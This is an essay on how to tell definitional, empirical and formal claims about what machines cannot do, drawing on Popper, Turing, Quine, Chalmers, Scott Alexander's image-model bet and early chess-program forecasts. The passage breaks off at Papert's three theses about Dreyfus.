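# Definitional and empirical limits on machines in AI forecasting

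## What it means to say that a machine cannot do something

People were making claims about what machines cannot do about a century before the first electronic computers, and such claims still feed into forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), into contracts and into law. Nearly all of them share one grammar, "a machine cannot do X". They do not share much else. Some are true because of what a word means, some are predictions that may fail, and a few are theorems. A forecaster who mixes these up can end up very confident for no good reason. Here are three to sort:

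- A computer cannot be an author.
- No program will beat this chess master within ten years.
- No program decides, for every program, whether it halts.

A *definitional limit* is a claim that machines cannot do X which is true because of what people take X to mean, whatever machines do. For example, someone might say that a computer cannot be an author, and mean by "author" a human being who writes something and takes responsibility for it. That claim is true because a computer is not a human being, and it would stay true no matter how many novels computers wrote or how good the novels were.

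The chess sentence, by contrast, would be false if the master lost to a program, perhaps in year six. The chess master David Levy bet money on a claim of this form in 1968. Such a claim is an *empirical limit*, meaning a claim that machines cannot or will not do X which some possible observation would show to be false. A claim can be empirical in this sense whether it rests on good evidence or on a hunch.

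A program halts if it finishes instead of running forever. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will halt. The sentence about halting is therefore a *formal limit*, which is a mathematical theorem that no system meeting certain exact definitions can have a certain property. No observation can overturn it, just as none can overturn the claim about authors, but it took a proof to establish because it doesn't follow from the meaning of the word "halt" alone. The words "for every program" matter, since a checker that gets most programs right doesn't contradict the theorem.

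### Falsifiability, "never" and "some day"

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the standard account of the idea that a claim about the world should run some risk of failure. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Popper (1959) sought to distinguish empirical science from logic, mathematics and metaphysics. He proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. More exactly, a theory is *falsifiable* if it rules out at least one possible report of a particular observable event, whether or not that report is true. In the opening chapter, he gives the example that "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather could contradict it.

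Popper drew this line between two kinds of meaningful statement, and it irritated him when readers took it for a test of whether a sentence means anything. Calling a claim about machines definitional therefore means only that the claim gives no information about what machines will do, not that it is meaningless.

The claim "no machine will ever do X" has the form that Popper gave to laws of nature, which he liked to rewrite as prohibitions. He restated the law of conservation of energy, for example, as "There is no perpetual motion machine". A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but no amount of waiting confirms it. After seventy years without a machine that does X, one could still appear in the seventy-first, and nobody can search all of space and time to rule that out. The claim "some day a machine will do X" has the opposite problem, because one success proves it but no number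 of failures refutes it. Adding a date to either claim solves the problem, since the claim can then be checked once the date has passed.

| Claim | If a machine does X | If years pass and no machine does X |
|---|---|---|
| No machine will ever do X | The claim is false | The claim remains open |
| Some day a machine will do X | The claim is true | The claim remains open |
| No machine will do X within ten years | The claim is false, if the success comes in time | The claim is true once the ten years are over |

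The claim that a machine will "never" do something is stronger than the claim that it will not do it within ten years, because it rules out everything the dated claim rules out and much more. Although no one can ever confirm it, it is more useful to a forecaster than the claim that a machine will do the thing "some day", which no one can ever refute.

A claim that something will happen "some day" can be made testable by adding detail. Popper's example is the claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists, which no failed search could refute on its own. Attempts to find the element failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. This made the claim part of a theory that could be shown to be wrong. Someone who thinks that a machine will some day do X can likewise make the claim testable by specifying how much computing power it will take,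 or what method will do it, and by when.

A single counterexample does not always refute a claim. Popper thought that refuting a theory required an effect other people could check, not just a few stray reports. How much this matters depends on the claim. One properly witnessed defeat is enough to refute the sentence about the chess master, because that sentence is about a single event. The general claim that machines play chess badly could still be true after a machine won a game or two.

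### One sentence, two readings

Each sentence so far has had one meaning, but in real arguments the same words often have two. Popper discusses the example "lead melts at about 335°C" (his figure). The philosopher Hans Cornelius held that this is part of the definition of "lead", so a metal that resembled lead in every other way but melted at another temperature would not be lead. Popper took the sentence as a statement of fact, that an element with a certain atomic structure always melts at that temperature, whatever anyone calls it. Popper's claim could therefore turn out to be false, while Cornelius's could not because he had made it true by definition.

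"A computer cannot be an author" can also be read as either a definitional or an empirical limit. As a definitional limit, it means that only human beings count as authors. As an empirical limit, it means roughly that no program will write a novel that people who do not know its origin will buy and enjoy.

1. Only a human being can be an author.
2. So no computer will ever be an author.
3. So readers will always need human beings to write their novels.

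The step from 1 to 2 is fine, but the step from 2 to 3 is not, because 2 is true only on the definitional reading and 3 needs the empirical one. The mistake is tempting because the definitional reading is so easy to defend. If the novelist is shown an excellent book that a program wrote, he or she can correctly answer that no human being wrote it, so it has no author. Giving the same correct answer about more books may make 2 seem more certain, but it provides no evidence for the forecast about readers.

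An engineer can also make the mistake in the other direction, by citing a machine-written bestseller to refute a novelist who meant only that authors are people. In either case, it helps to ask what result would make the speaker withdraw the claim. If no result would, the speaker may still be right, and the point may matter for who gets the royalties, but the claim doesn't support any prediction about the books.

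### Turing's attempt to pull the readings apart

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) made this kind of distinction at the start of the debate about machine intelligence, when it examined the odd complaint that machines cannot make mistakes. Turing separated errors of functioning, where a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, where a machine prints something false. Philosophers who discuss machines usually mean mathematical fictions that never break down, so these machines cannot make errors of functioning by definition. They can still make errors of conclusion, since a machine could print "0 = 1" repeatedly, and one that drew general conclusions from experience would sometimes draw wrong ones. The absence of errors of functioning therefore doesn't help someone who hopes to identify a machine by its perfect arithmetic, and Turing added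 that a machine built to deceive could make mistakes on purpose.

Turing treated the question "Can machines think?" more drastically, by replacing it with a game. He argued that if the answer depended on how people commonly use "machine" and "think", one would have to find it by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator puts typed questions to both and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. This *imitation game* replaces a disputed word with a *standard*, a test for judging whether an ability is present.

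This standard let Turing make a forecast that could fail. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He also forecast that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Either forecast could have come true without the other.

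Turing knew that the imitation game was an imperfect replacement for the question of whether machines can think. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might similarly lose because it thinks in a very unhuman way. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Success in the game was therefore meant to count for much more than failure. His general question, whether there are *imaginable* digital computers that would do well, also has the "some day" form, so an actual computer's poor performance has no bearing on it. Such a performance could count only against his fifty-year forecast.

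Turing next considered what he called arguments from various disabilities, which grant that machines can do many things but hold that no machine will ever do X. His candidates for X include having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream. He observed that people usually offer no support for these claims, and guessed that they generalize from the machines they have seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each made for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the limits people had noticed came from machines' small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand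 digits was very rare.

On this account, the disabilities are empirical limits that people have inferred from a bad sample. That seems right for learning from experience but less clearly right for the whole list, as Turing conceded when he wrote that such criticisms are often disguised arguments about consciousness. If someone describes a method by which a machine could do X, the critic is unimpressed, since any method a machine uses must be mechanical and therefore "rather base". A critic who answers this way is no longer making a prediction about what machines can do. Ada Lovelace's objection of 1842, that a computing engine originates nothing, can be read as a definitional or an empirical claim. Turing dealt more briefly with the view that thinking belongs to the immortal soul and that machines have none, remarking that people who hold it would probably take no interest in any criterion.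 He treated formal limits separately. He accepted the theorems, one of which was his own, and replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of similar limits.

In *The Threats to Computing Science*, a keynote talk in Texas, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1984) complained that Turing had confused a young discipline by raising the question of whether machines can think. Dijkstra called it "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He did not elaborate, but the remark is usually taken to mean that once people agree about everything a machine does, the only question left is which verb to use. Nobody disputes how a submarine moves through water. English speakers happen not to call it swimming, and calling it that would not change how the submarine moves.

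Turing is an odd target, since he himself called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The comparison also works only when the facts are already known. People who asked in 1984 whether a program could ever hold a sensible conversation were asking what programs could do, not what a verb means. And someone who wonders whether a machine feels anything will say there is more to find out than how it behaves.

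### Quine's objection

Everything above relies on a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which philosophers call *analytic* and *synthetic* truths. The best-known attack on it is the philosopher Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). The stock example of an analytic truth is "No bachelor is married", which becomes a truth of logic when "bachelor" is replaced with "unmarried man". Quine asked what makes the two expressions synonyms. A dictionary doesn't explain this, because it only records that people already use them as synonyms. Applying to the same things isn't enough either, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps do that too, yet they differ in meaning. One could require that the expressions apply to the same things *necessarily*, but Quine thought that this word makes sense only to someone who already understands "analytic". He concluded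 that nobody had drawn the boundary between analytic and synthetic truths.

Quine raised a stronger objection to the distinction. He held that we test our beliefs against experience together, not one at a time. When an observation conflicts with them, we can choose which to give up, so a person can keep any sentence by changing enough others. No sentence is permanently safe either, and Quine pointed out that there had been proposals to revise even a basic law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics. On this view, definitional and empirical claims differ only in how reluctant people are to give them up, and calling a limit on machines "definitional" might just express that reluctance. A person who has lost the chess bet can insist that the program had secret help, and a person who is sure that only human beings are authors may drop the idea in twenty years.

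Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, answered with two imaginary conversations. In one, somebody says that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a hard piece of mathematical logic. In the other, somebody says that the three-year-old is an adult. We do not believe the first speaker, but we would if the child explained the theory and answered questions about it. We do not *understand* the second speaker, and nothing he could show us would prove his claim literally true. Grice and Strawson accepted that people may give up any sentence, but they distinguished admitting that a sentence was false from changing what its words mean.

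Their example is a little weaker than they supposed. Some strange biology might bring a body to maturity in three years, and people would then argue about whether "adult" refers to physical maturity or age. But they would be arguing because nobody had asked the speaker which he meant.

In *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, Chalmers (2011) borrows a procedure from Rudolf Carnap for finding out what a speaker means by a word. The questioner describes possible cases and notes whether the speaker would apply the word to each. In Chalmers's example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. When shown a tidy unmarried man of 25, Fred replies that bachelors must be over 30. When shown a man of 35 in a spotless apartment, he points to the mess in the sock drawer. Fred can defend his sentence this way forever, as Quine said. But suppose Fred would have agreed that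 the tidy 25-year-old was a bachelor if someone had described the man to him at the outset. Then Fred has saved his sentence by changing its meaning, and we can identify when he changed it.

This suggests a modest reply to Quine, which is that people who argue about machines only need to agree, at a given time, on what would count against a given claim. They do not need a boundary between definitional and empirical claims that holds for all sentences and all time. Quine leaves some room for this, since he exempted definitions that introduce a new notation purely as an abbreviation, where he found the synonymy "really transparent". Two people who write down what "beat" means in their bet come close to that. Popper, too, had admitted well before Quine wrote that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form whether its defenders treat it as a set of definitions. That depends on whether they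 decide not to rescue it by redefinition. They may change a definition, but then they have a new theory, which must be tested again from the beginning.

The reply has weak spots. An agreement covers only the cases that somebody thought of, and the two people with the chess bet may never have considered a program that takes advice from a human player between moves. The agreed test could also be a poor one, since two people could agree that a machine thinks if it can add. Finally, someone might expect that only a thinking machine could win at chess, then study a program that wins and conclude in good faith that chess needed less thought than it had seemed to. Either the word "thinking" has changed its meaning or the person has found something out, and Chalmers lists this among the questions that Carnap's procedure leaves open. The answer matters little for forecasting, because either way the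 old prediction failed and any new one needs its own terms.

Accepting this reply means giving up on sorting sentences into definitional and empirical limits once and for all, because the labels apply to what a particular person means by a sentence at a particular time. "A computer cannot be an author" may be a definitional limit when a copyright lawyer says it, but an empirical one when a publisher does, in which case a book published next spring could refute it.

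## How to turn a claimed limit into a testable prediction

A publisher who says that a computer cannot be an author, and means it as a forecast, has still given a forecaster very little to check. On the empirical reading, the claim was only *roughly* that no program will write a novel that people who do not know its origin will buy and enjoy. How many people, and by when? Five steps get rid of the "roughly":

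1. Ask what observation the claim rules out.
2. Remove the disputed word and restate the claim without it.
3. Fix the task, the standard, the date and the judge.
4. Check that someone who knew every future fact could settle the claim without asking what it means.
5. Ask whether the person who made the claim accepts the restatement.

Suppose the publisher answers the first question by saying she would withdraw her claim if a program's novel sold well and its readers liked it. That answer is still vague, but it is enough to continue with the other steps. If she says no book could make her withdraw the claim, the procedure stops there.

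### Removing the disputed word

The second step is what Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls the method of elimination. He starts with William James's puzzle about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing its front, right side, back and left side. People who agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment can still disagree about the answer, but only about how to use the words "go round".

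Chalmers bans the disputed word rather than asking for a definition, because people often find it hard to say what they mean by a word. The two sides then look for a sentence without the word that they still disagree about, where resolving that disagreement would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly about words, and if they can't, it probably was. For example, two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about once they can't say "planet".

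Suppose a novelist says that a computer cannot be an author and an engineer says that it can. If they restate their claims without the word "author", they may discover that the novelist expects machine-written novels to sell badly and the engineer expects them to sell well, a difference they could bet on. Or they may discover that they both expect good sales and both think the royalties should go to the program's owner, in which case they may disagree only about the word.

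Chalmers has a variant, the *subscript gambit*, for disputes in which each side already has a definition. Each definition gets its own term: an author₁ is a human being who writes a book and takes responsibility for it, and an author₂ is anything that produces a novel readers enjoy. The novelist and the engineer can agree at once that no computer is an author₁, then discuss whether one will be an author₂. Chalmers thinks further argument about which is *really* an author would usually be pointless, except when the word itself has consequences, as it can in a contract or a law.

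Some replacements only seem to work. If the people arguing about Pluto agree to let the president of an astronomical society decide what "planet" means, they can settle their dispute by finding out what the president thinks. Chalmers doesn't count this, because it tells them only how to use the word. "No copyright office will register a program as an author before 2035" can be tested, but it has the same defect, because it is about what copyright offices will do rather than what programs can write.

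The method is a rule of thumb, as Chalmers says. If the new sentence contains another disputed word, one has to ban that word too and try again.

### Fixing the terms

Without the word "author", the publisher's claim might become "no program will produce a novel that sells well and that readers enjoy". The third step adds details:

> Before 1 January 2030, no program will write a novel of at least 60,000 words, from instructions of at most 200 words and without human editing, that sells 50,000 copies within a year to buyers who do not know its origin.

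The numbers are arbitrary, but each detail prevents a dispute. Without the limits on instructions and editing, an editor could rewrite every page and credit the program. If buyers knew where the book came from, some would buy it out of curiosity and others would refuse to. An accountant could judge the result, given the sales figures and a record of what people typed into the program.

The fourth step is the "clarity test" from decision analysis, the study of how to make decisions under uncertainty. Howard (1988) wrote in *Decision Analysis* that the test makes sure "we know what we are talking about". It involves an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every event and measurement, past and future, but has no judgment. An event is well defined if the clairvoyant can say whether it happened without asking any questions.

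The draft above leaves out the publisher's condition that readers enjoy the book. Putting it back as worded would make the draft fail this test, because the clairvoyant knows who finished the book and what they told their friends, but not how much of this counts as enjoyment. "An average rating of at least four out of five from the first thousand buyers who rate it" would pass. Small gaps can cause trouble even in a carefully written question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) has a checklist for vetting forecasting questions, which includes whether a cutoff means "at least 50%" or "more than 50%" and whether a technicality could settle the question against its spirit.

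The clairvoyant also knows things that nobody else may ever find out, such as whether the program's owner secretly hired a ghost-writer. So a claim that passes the test has a clear meaning, but a real judge may have no way to check it.

Finally, the publisher should see the resulting prediction. She may reply that sales prove nothing, and that she meant that no program's novel will still have readers in fifty years. That is a different prediction, and it takes much longer to test. It is better to find this out before a program writes a bestseller, because afterward it is hard to tell whether she is correcting a misreading or making an excuse.

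### Predictions from philosophical arguments

Many well-known claims about what machines cannot do come from philosophers who were not trying to make forecasts. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) propose a way to get forecasts from such arguments. They count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including a claim that something is impossible, because anyone who believes it should expect a different future from someone who doesn't. If an argument contains no falsifiable statement, they look for one in the intuitions behind it. They do this even with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment that people often take to make no testable predictions.

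They aim to find "the most reasonable falsifiable version" of the argument before asking whether it is true. This takes some restraint, because it would be easy to use the first trick in Schopenhauer's handbook on winning arguments, which is to stretch an opponent's claim as far as it will go while keeping one's own as narrow as possible.

The philosopher may reject the resulting prediction. Armstrong and colleagues do not think this rejection necessarily ruins the prediction, which seems to conflict with the fifth step. I'd resolve the conflict by asking what the prediction is for.

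A forecaster can use a prediction attributed to a philosopher, even if the philosopher disowns it, as long as there is some independent reason to believe it. But if the prediction fails, that is poor evidence against the philosopher's actual view.

Turning a claimed limit into a testable prediction also tends to weaken the claim. Bruce Edmonds, building on the "No Free Lunch" theorems, showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This still allows a program that outperforms every human in every situation humans will ever meet. As a forecast, then, the result rules out almost nothing, although it first seems to rule out AI altogether. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem makes AI impossible, but his argument similarly reduces to the prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI.

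Spelling out an argument's hidden assumptions may narrow its claim further. The claim then covers only futures in which those assumptions hold, which makes it less informative but more likely to be true. Armstrong and colleagues recommend spelling out even assumptions that the author never consciously made, because experts who seem to disagree about everything may turn out to disagree about only one assumption. They found little published advice on how to do this and call it more of an art than a science.

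Hidden assumptions are harder to find when a forecast rests on a pattern rather than an argument. Armstrong and colleagues suggest checking such a forecast by imagining that history had gone a little differently. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, predicts a new technological revolution from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. With a different climate, or less coal in Europe, those revolutions could have come at very different times, so the pattern looks rather accidental. The same check would have helped someone in 2000 who argued that because no program had written a readable story in fifty years, none would in the next fifty. If fast, cheap computers had arrived decades earlier, the run of failures might have been much shorter.

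### How much one success should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a computer cannot be an author. A program then writes a novel that passes the publisher's test. How sure should he be now?

On the definitional reading, he is 80% sure that people reserve the word "author" for human beings. Whether they do has no effect on how well programs write, so the success was equally likely either way. Say that its probability was 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the chance that the limit is real *and* the program succeeds by the total chance that the program succeeds:

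(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8

His belief stays at 80%, as it would if 0.3 were replaced on both sides by the same positive number.

On the empirical reading, he is 80% sure that no program of the period is good enough to pass. If he is right, a pass should almost never happen, but we can give it a probability of 0.01 to allow for a secret ghost-writer or a mistaken judge. If he is wrong, a pass is likely but not certain, since even a good program may write a book that sells badly. Give that a probability of 0.6:

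(0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.008 ÷ 0.128 = 0.0625

His belief should fall to 6.25%. In betting terms, he has gone from 4 to 1 on to 15 to 1 against.

A forecaster who mistakenly applies the answer from the first calculation to the second claim remains 80% sure that programs can't write novels that sell, which makes him almost thirteen times as confident as he should be.

If the program had failed, the forecaster's belief in the empirical limit would have risen only to about 91%, because in this example even a good enough program fails 40% of the time. If a careless judge would pass a bad book one time in five, the 0.01 becomes 0.2, and a success lowers his belief only to about 57%.

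The most useful tests are therefore those whose results are much more likely on one view than on the other. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such questions in the debate about AI risk by interviewing 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters. They found 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views.

### A wager on image models

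In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander publicly took a vague claim through most of these steps. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. It usually drew the right things but combined them wrongly. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, he got spheres and cubes in the wrong places. The ability to combine things correctly is called *compositionality*. Alexander expected slightly better models to solve most of the problem. A reader called Vitor replied that the problem came from the lack of "an actual internal world model", and offered to bet if someone could suggest terms.

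Alexander (2022), in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, set out the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best image model they could get access to would receive five prompts, asking for:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library who has a raven on her shoulder, with a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- as digital art, a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
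- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was right "in every particular". The stake was $100, and the writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later Alexander announced he had won. He had tried the prompts on Imagen, a Google model, and thought it got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he was lenient about whether a robot in a little hat counted as a farmer. Parti, another Google model, got only two prompts right, although it got a third right in its eleventh picture.

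Many of Alexander's readers disagreed with the verdict. Surge AI, which employs people to evaluate AI systems, showed the Imagen pictures to ten of its raters, and only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five over the best llama, partly because some did not think the globe on its rear was a bell. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Some also pointed out that the cat prompt is ambiguous, since it could mean that the man is wearing the hat. Alexander agreed to wait for the original date.

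The judging stayed difficult. The Metaculus forecasting question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) depended on the judgment of Edwin Chen of Surge AI. The 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but Chen decided that only two of the five prompts had been met, so the forecasters had misjudged either the models or how Chen would grade them. Late in 2024, a forum post called *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* reported four passes for Google's newer model. Alexander gave the same model three, because he could not see the lipstick that one prompt required on the fox.

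The final result was much clearer. Alexander (2025) reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT 4o had got all five prompts right on 1 June 2025. Gwern agreed, and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

| Date | Model | Who judged | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
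| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | 2 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | Forum post | 4 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Gwern | 5 |

"Right in every particular" fails the clairvoyance test because a clairvoyant who knew the colour of every pixel would still have to ask how orange a basketball can be and still count as red. This ambiguity mattered a great deal while the models were close to passing, but hardly at all once they were good.

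### What the wager left out

The day after Alexander's second announcement, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but not that AI had therefore mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them. Marcus also wrote a new prompt for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. ChatGPT 4o failed it four times in a row. Alexander himself had reported a failure on a harder prompt.

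Vitor had accepted the terms, so he lost fairly. But he had made one claim about how image models work and another about what they would draw, and the bet tested only the second. Someone who shares his view could say that the newer models have an internal world model, or that the five pictures never required one, and the bet doesn't help us choose between these explanations. Keeping the prompts secret until the day of the test, for example, could at least have addressed the worry that the models had been trained on them.

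Marcus made a new prediction that clear failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. "Easy" is vague, but he had already supplied most of the details needed to replace it, since he had found half a dozen failures in under an hour and thought a teenager could recognize them. Taking the terms from a sceptic's own writing also helps keep what the sceptic cares about. Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who is more optimistic about progress, did this in a separate bet at 10 to 1 odds, using criteria from two of Marcus's essays.

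Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that can be settled soon and without argument may have little to do with what people want to know, and the questions people most want answered may take decades to resolve. They suggest asking several short-term questions, each closely related to the long-term outcome but not to the others. Alexander's five prompts were too similar for that, since a model that can draw a cat in a hat can probably draw a fox in lipstick. A better set might include labelling the parts of an object and finding the mistakes in a finished picture, both of which Marcus had seen models get wrong.

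Sometimes the disputed word cannot be replaced. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". If its speakers banned that word, they could no longer state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. He thinks this problem is rare in English and arises only for very basic concepts. Someone who says that no machine can be good may be using such a concept. A forecaster who fails to find a replacement has not shown that the dispute is empty, but has nothing to forecast until someone finds one.

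### Claims that machines have succeeded

Marcus's complaint about the word "mastered" concerned a claimed achievement, and claimed achievements, like claimed limits, need to be turned into testable predictions. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have been reported to have reached human-level intelligence or discovered new science. Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that many of these reports are not refutable as published, and so do not meet Popper's condition for a scientific claim.

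When researchers report that a model has found a new proof, the proof might already have been in the model's training data, perhaps in another language, and outsiders usually can't search that data. They often can't repeat the experiment either, because companies keep updating their models. Without a full transcript, nobody can tell how much of the idea came from the researchers who wrote the prompts. A report that leaves out failed attempts may also make the model look better than it is. Mossel adds that a claim that AI sped up research requires a comparison with what the same people could have done without it.

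He proposes that researchers who make such claims publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model and the complete transcript. If they claim that AI made them more efficient, they should also list who worked on the project, how much effort each person put in and what resources they used.

These are good reasons for caution, but most of them do not show that the claims are unfalsifiable in Popper's sense. Finding a proof in the training data would refute the claim that it was not there, and a clairvoyant could settle the matter at once. The serious defect is that only the company can look. More disclosure would fix that, but it would not help with a claim that no possible observation could refute.

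Outsiders can also do more than Mossel's list suggests. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing where it came from, and anyone who finds an earlier publication of it can show that it was not new. Outsiders cannot easily work out how much the model contributed, so the transcript is especially valuable. Also requiring public training data would exclude every model whose developer keeps its data private, however strong the other evidence.

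Disclosure would do less to make the claims about human-level intelligence testable. Mossel cites a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, or AI about as broadly capable as people, in OpenAI's GPT-4. Even a clairvoyant who had read all the training data and every transcript would have to ask what counts as a spark before judging that claim.

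## Chess: from predictions about play to claims about thinking

The rules of chess settle who has won, so a forecast about which games a program will win is about as clear as a forecast about machines can be. People have also used chess to argue about whether machines think, which the rules don't settle. Between 1957 and 1997, forecasts about play and claims about thinking appeared together, often in the work of the same people.

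### A world champion by 1967

In a November 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, forecast that a digital computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He also expected that by then a computer would have proved an important new theorem and written music that critics admired. The chess forecast was an empirical claim with a deadline, and it failed because the programs of 1967 weren't good enough.

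In the same talk, Simon said there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He gave no test for this claim, and no chess tournament could have tested it. Almost forty years later, he explained his mistake about chess to a reporter in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He had expected programs to catch up with people through selectivity, knowing which few moves are worth considering. He had not understood that they would do it by *brute force*, examining enormous numbers of moves.

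### Dreyfus and the game against Mac Hack

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a RAND Corporation paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, quoted Simon's forecasts two years before they were due. It described a field that had stalled after early successes. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote. A ten-year-old novice had beaten the program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. As far as Dreyfus could see, the only advance in nine years was that machines now played badly on a full board instead of a six-by-six one.

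Dreyfus thought chess programs lacked a step that human players take. A player whom Simon had recorded thinking aloud first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, which Dreyfus called *zeroing in*, and only then worked through what he could do about it, which Dreyfus called *counting out*. Dreyfus argued that zeroing in could not be rapid unconscious counting, because a player who could count that well unconsciously would have no reason to switch to doing it slowly and consciously. In his view, programs could only count out, and in chess the number of move sequences soon becomes unmanageable. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, ways for each side to make three moves.

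It is hard to tell whether Dreyfus thought this limit was practical or one of principle. He calls the explosion of possibilities in chess "only a practical objection", since a machine could in principle calculate every line to the end. A few pages later he considers programs that use rules of thumb to calculate less. Such a program has to judge, for example, whether a piece is in danger. That depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and whether there is a forced mate, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program that leaves out these connections will play crudely, and one that includes them all will get stuck in a loop. Here Dreyfus thought the limits would become "a matter of principle". Human players avoid the loop by making their idea of danger only as precise as the move requires, but a digital computer "by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance".

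Dreyfus drew empirical conclusions from the last remark, although it sounds like a definitional limit. He wrote that significant progress in the areas of intelligence that included chess would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, and that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do.

In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with only Dreyfus's own phrase about amateur chess as comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT who had arranged the game, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that "no program can" might mean that no existing program does or that none possibly could. He asked whether Dreyfus would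 still say his denial had been true when he made it if a digital computer behaved intelligently tomorrow.

Dreyfus has the stronger case on the sentence about amateur chess. It begins with "Still", which marks it as a report on progress so far, and Papert omits that word when he quotes it. A program's success in 1967 cannot refute a report about the programs of 1965. But the claim that significant developments would need a new kind of computer is plainly about the future, so Mac Hack, which ran on an ordinary digital machine, can count against it.

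Beating Dreyfus was not much of an achievement. He called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, written by a chess coach, describes him as a beginner. Mac Hack's tournaments in Boston are better evidence of its strength, which was that of an amateur. As Greenblatt recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), the program lost four games and drew one in its first tournament, but won three and drew one in its third. Its best result was a draw with a player rated 1880, a rating he put close to that of the median tournament player.

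### Papert's three theses

Papert's memo is a furious piece of writing, but it contains a careful piece of sorting. He found three separate claims in Dreyfus:

1. There is a limit, somewhere, to what digital computers can achieve in principle.
2. Research on artificial intelligence has stagnated.
3. The limit is not far beyond what programs can already do.

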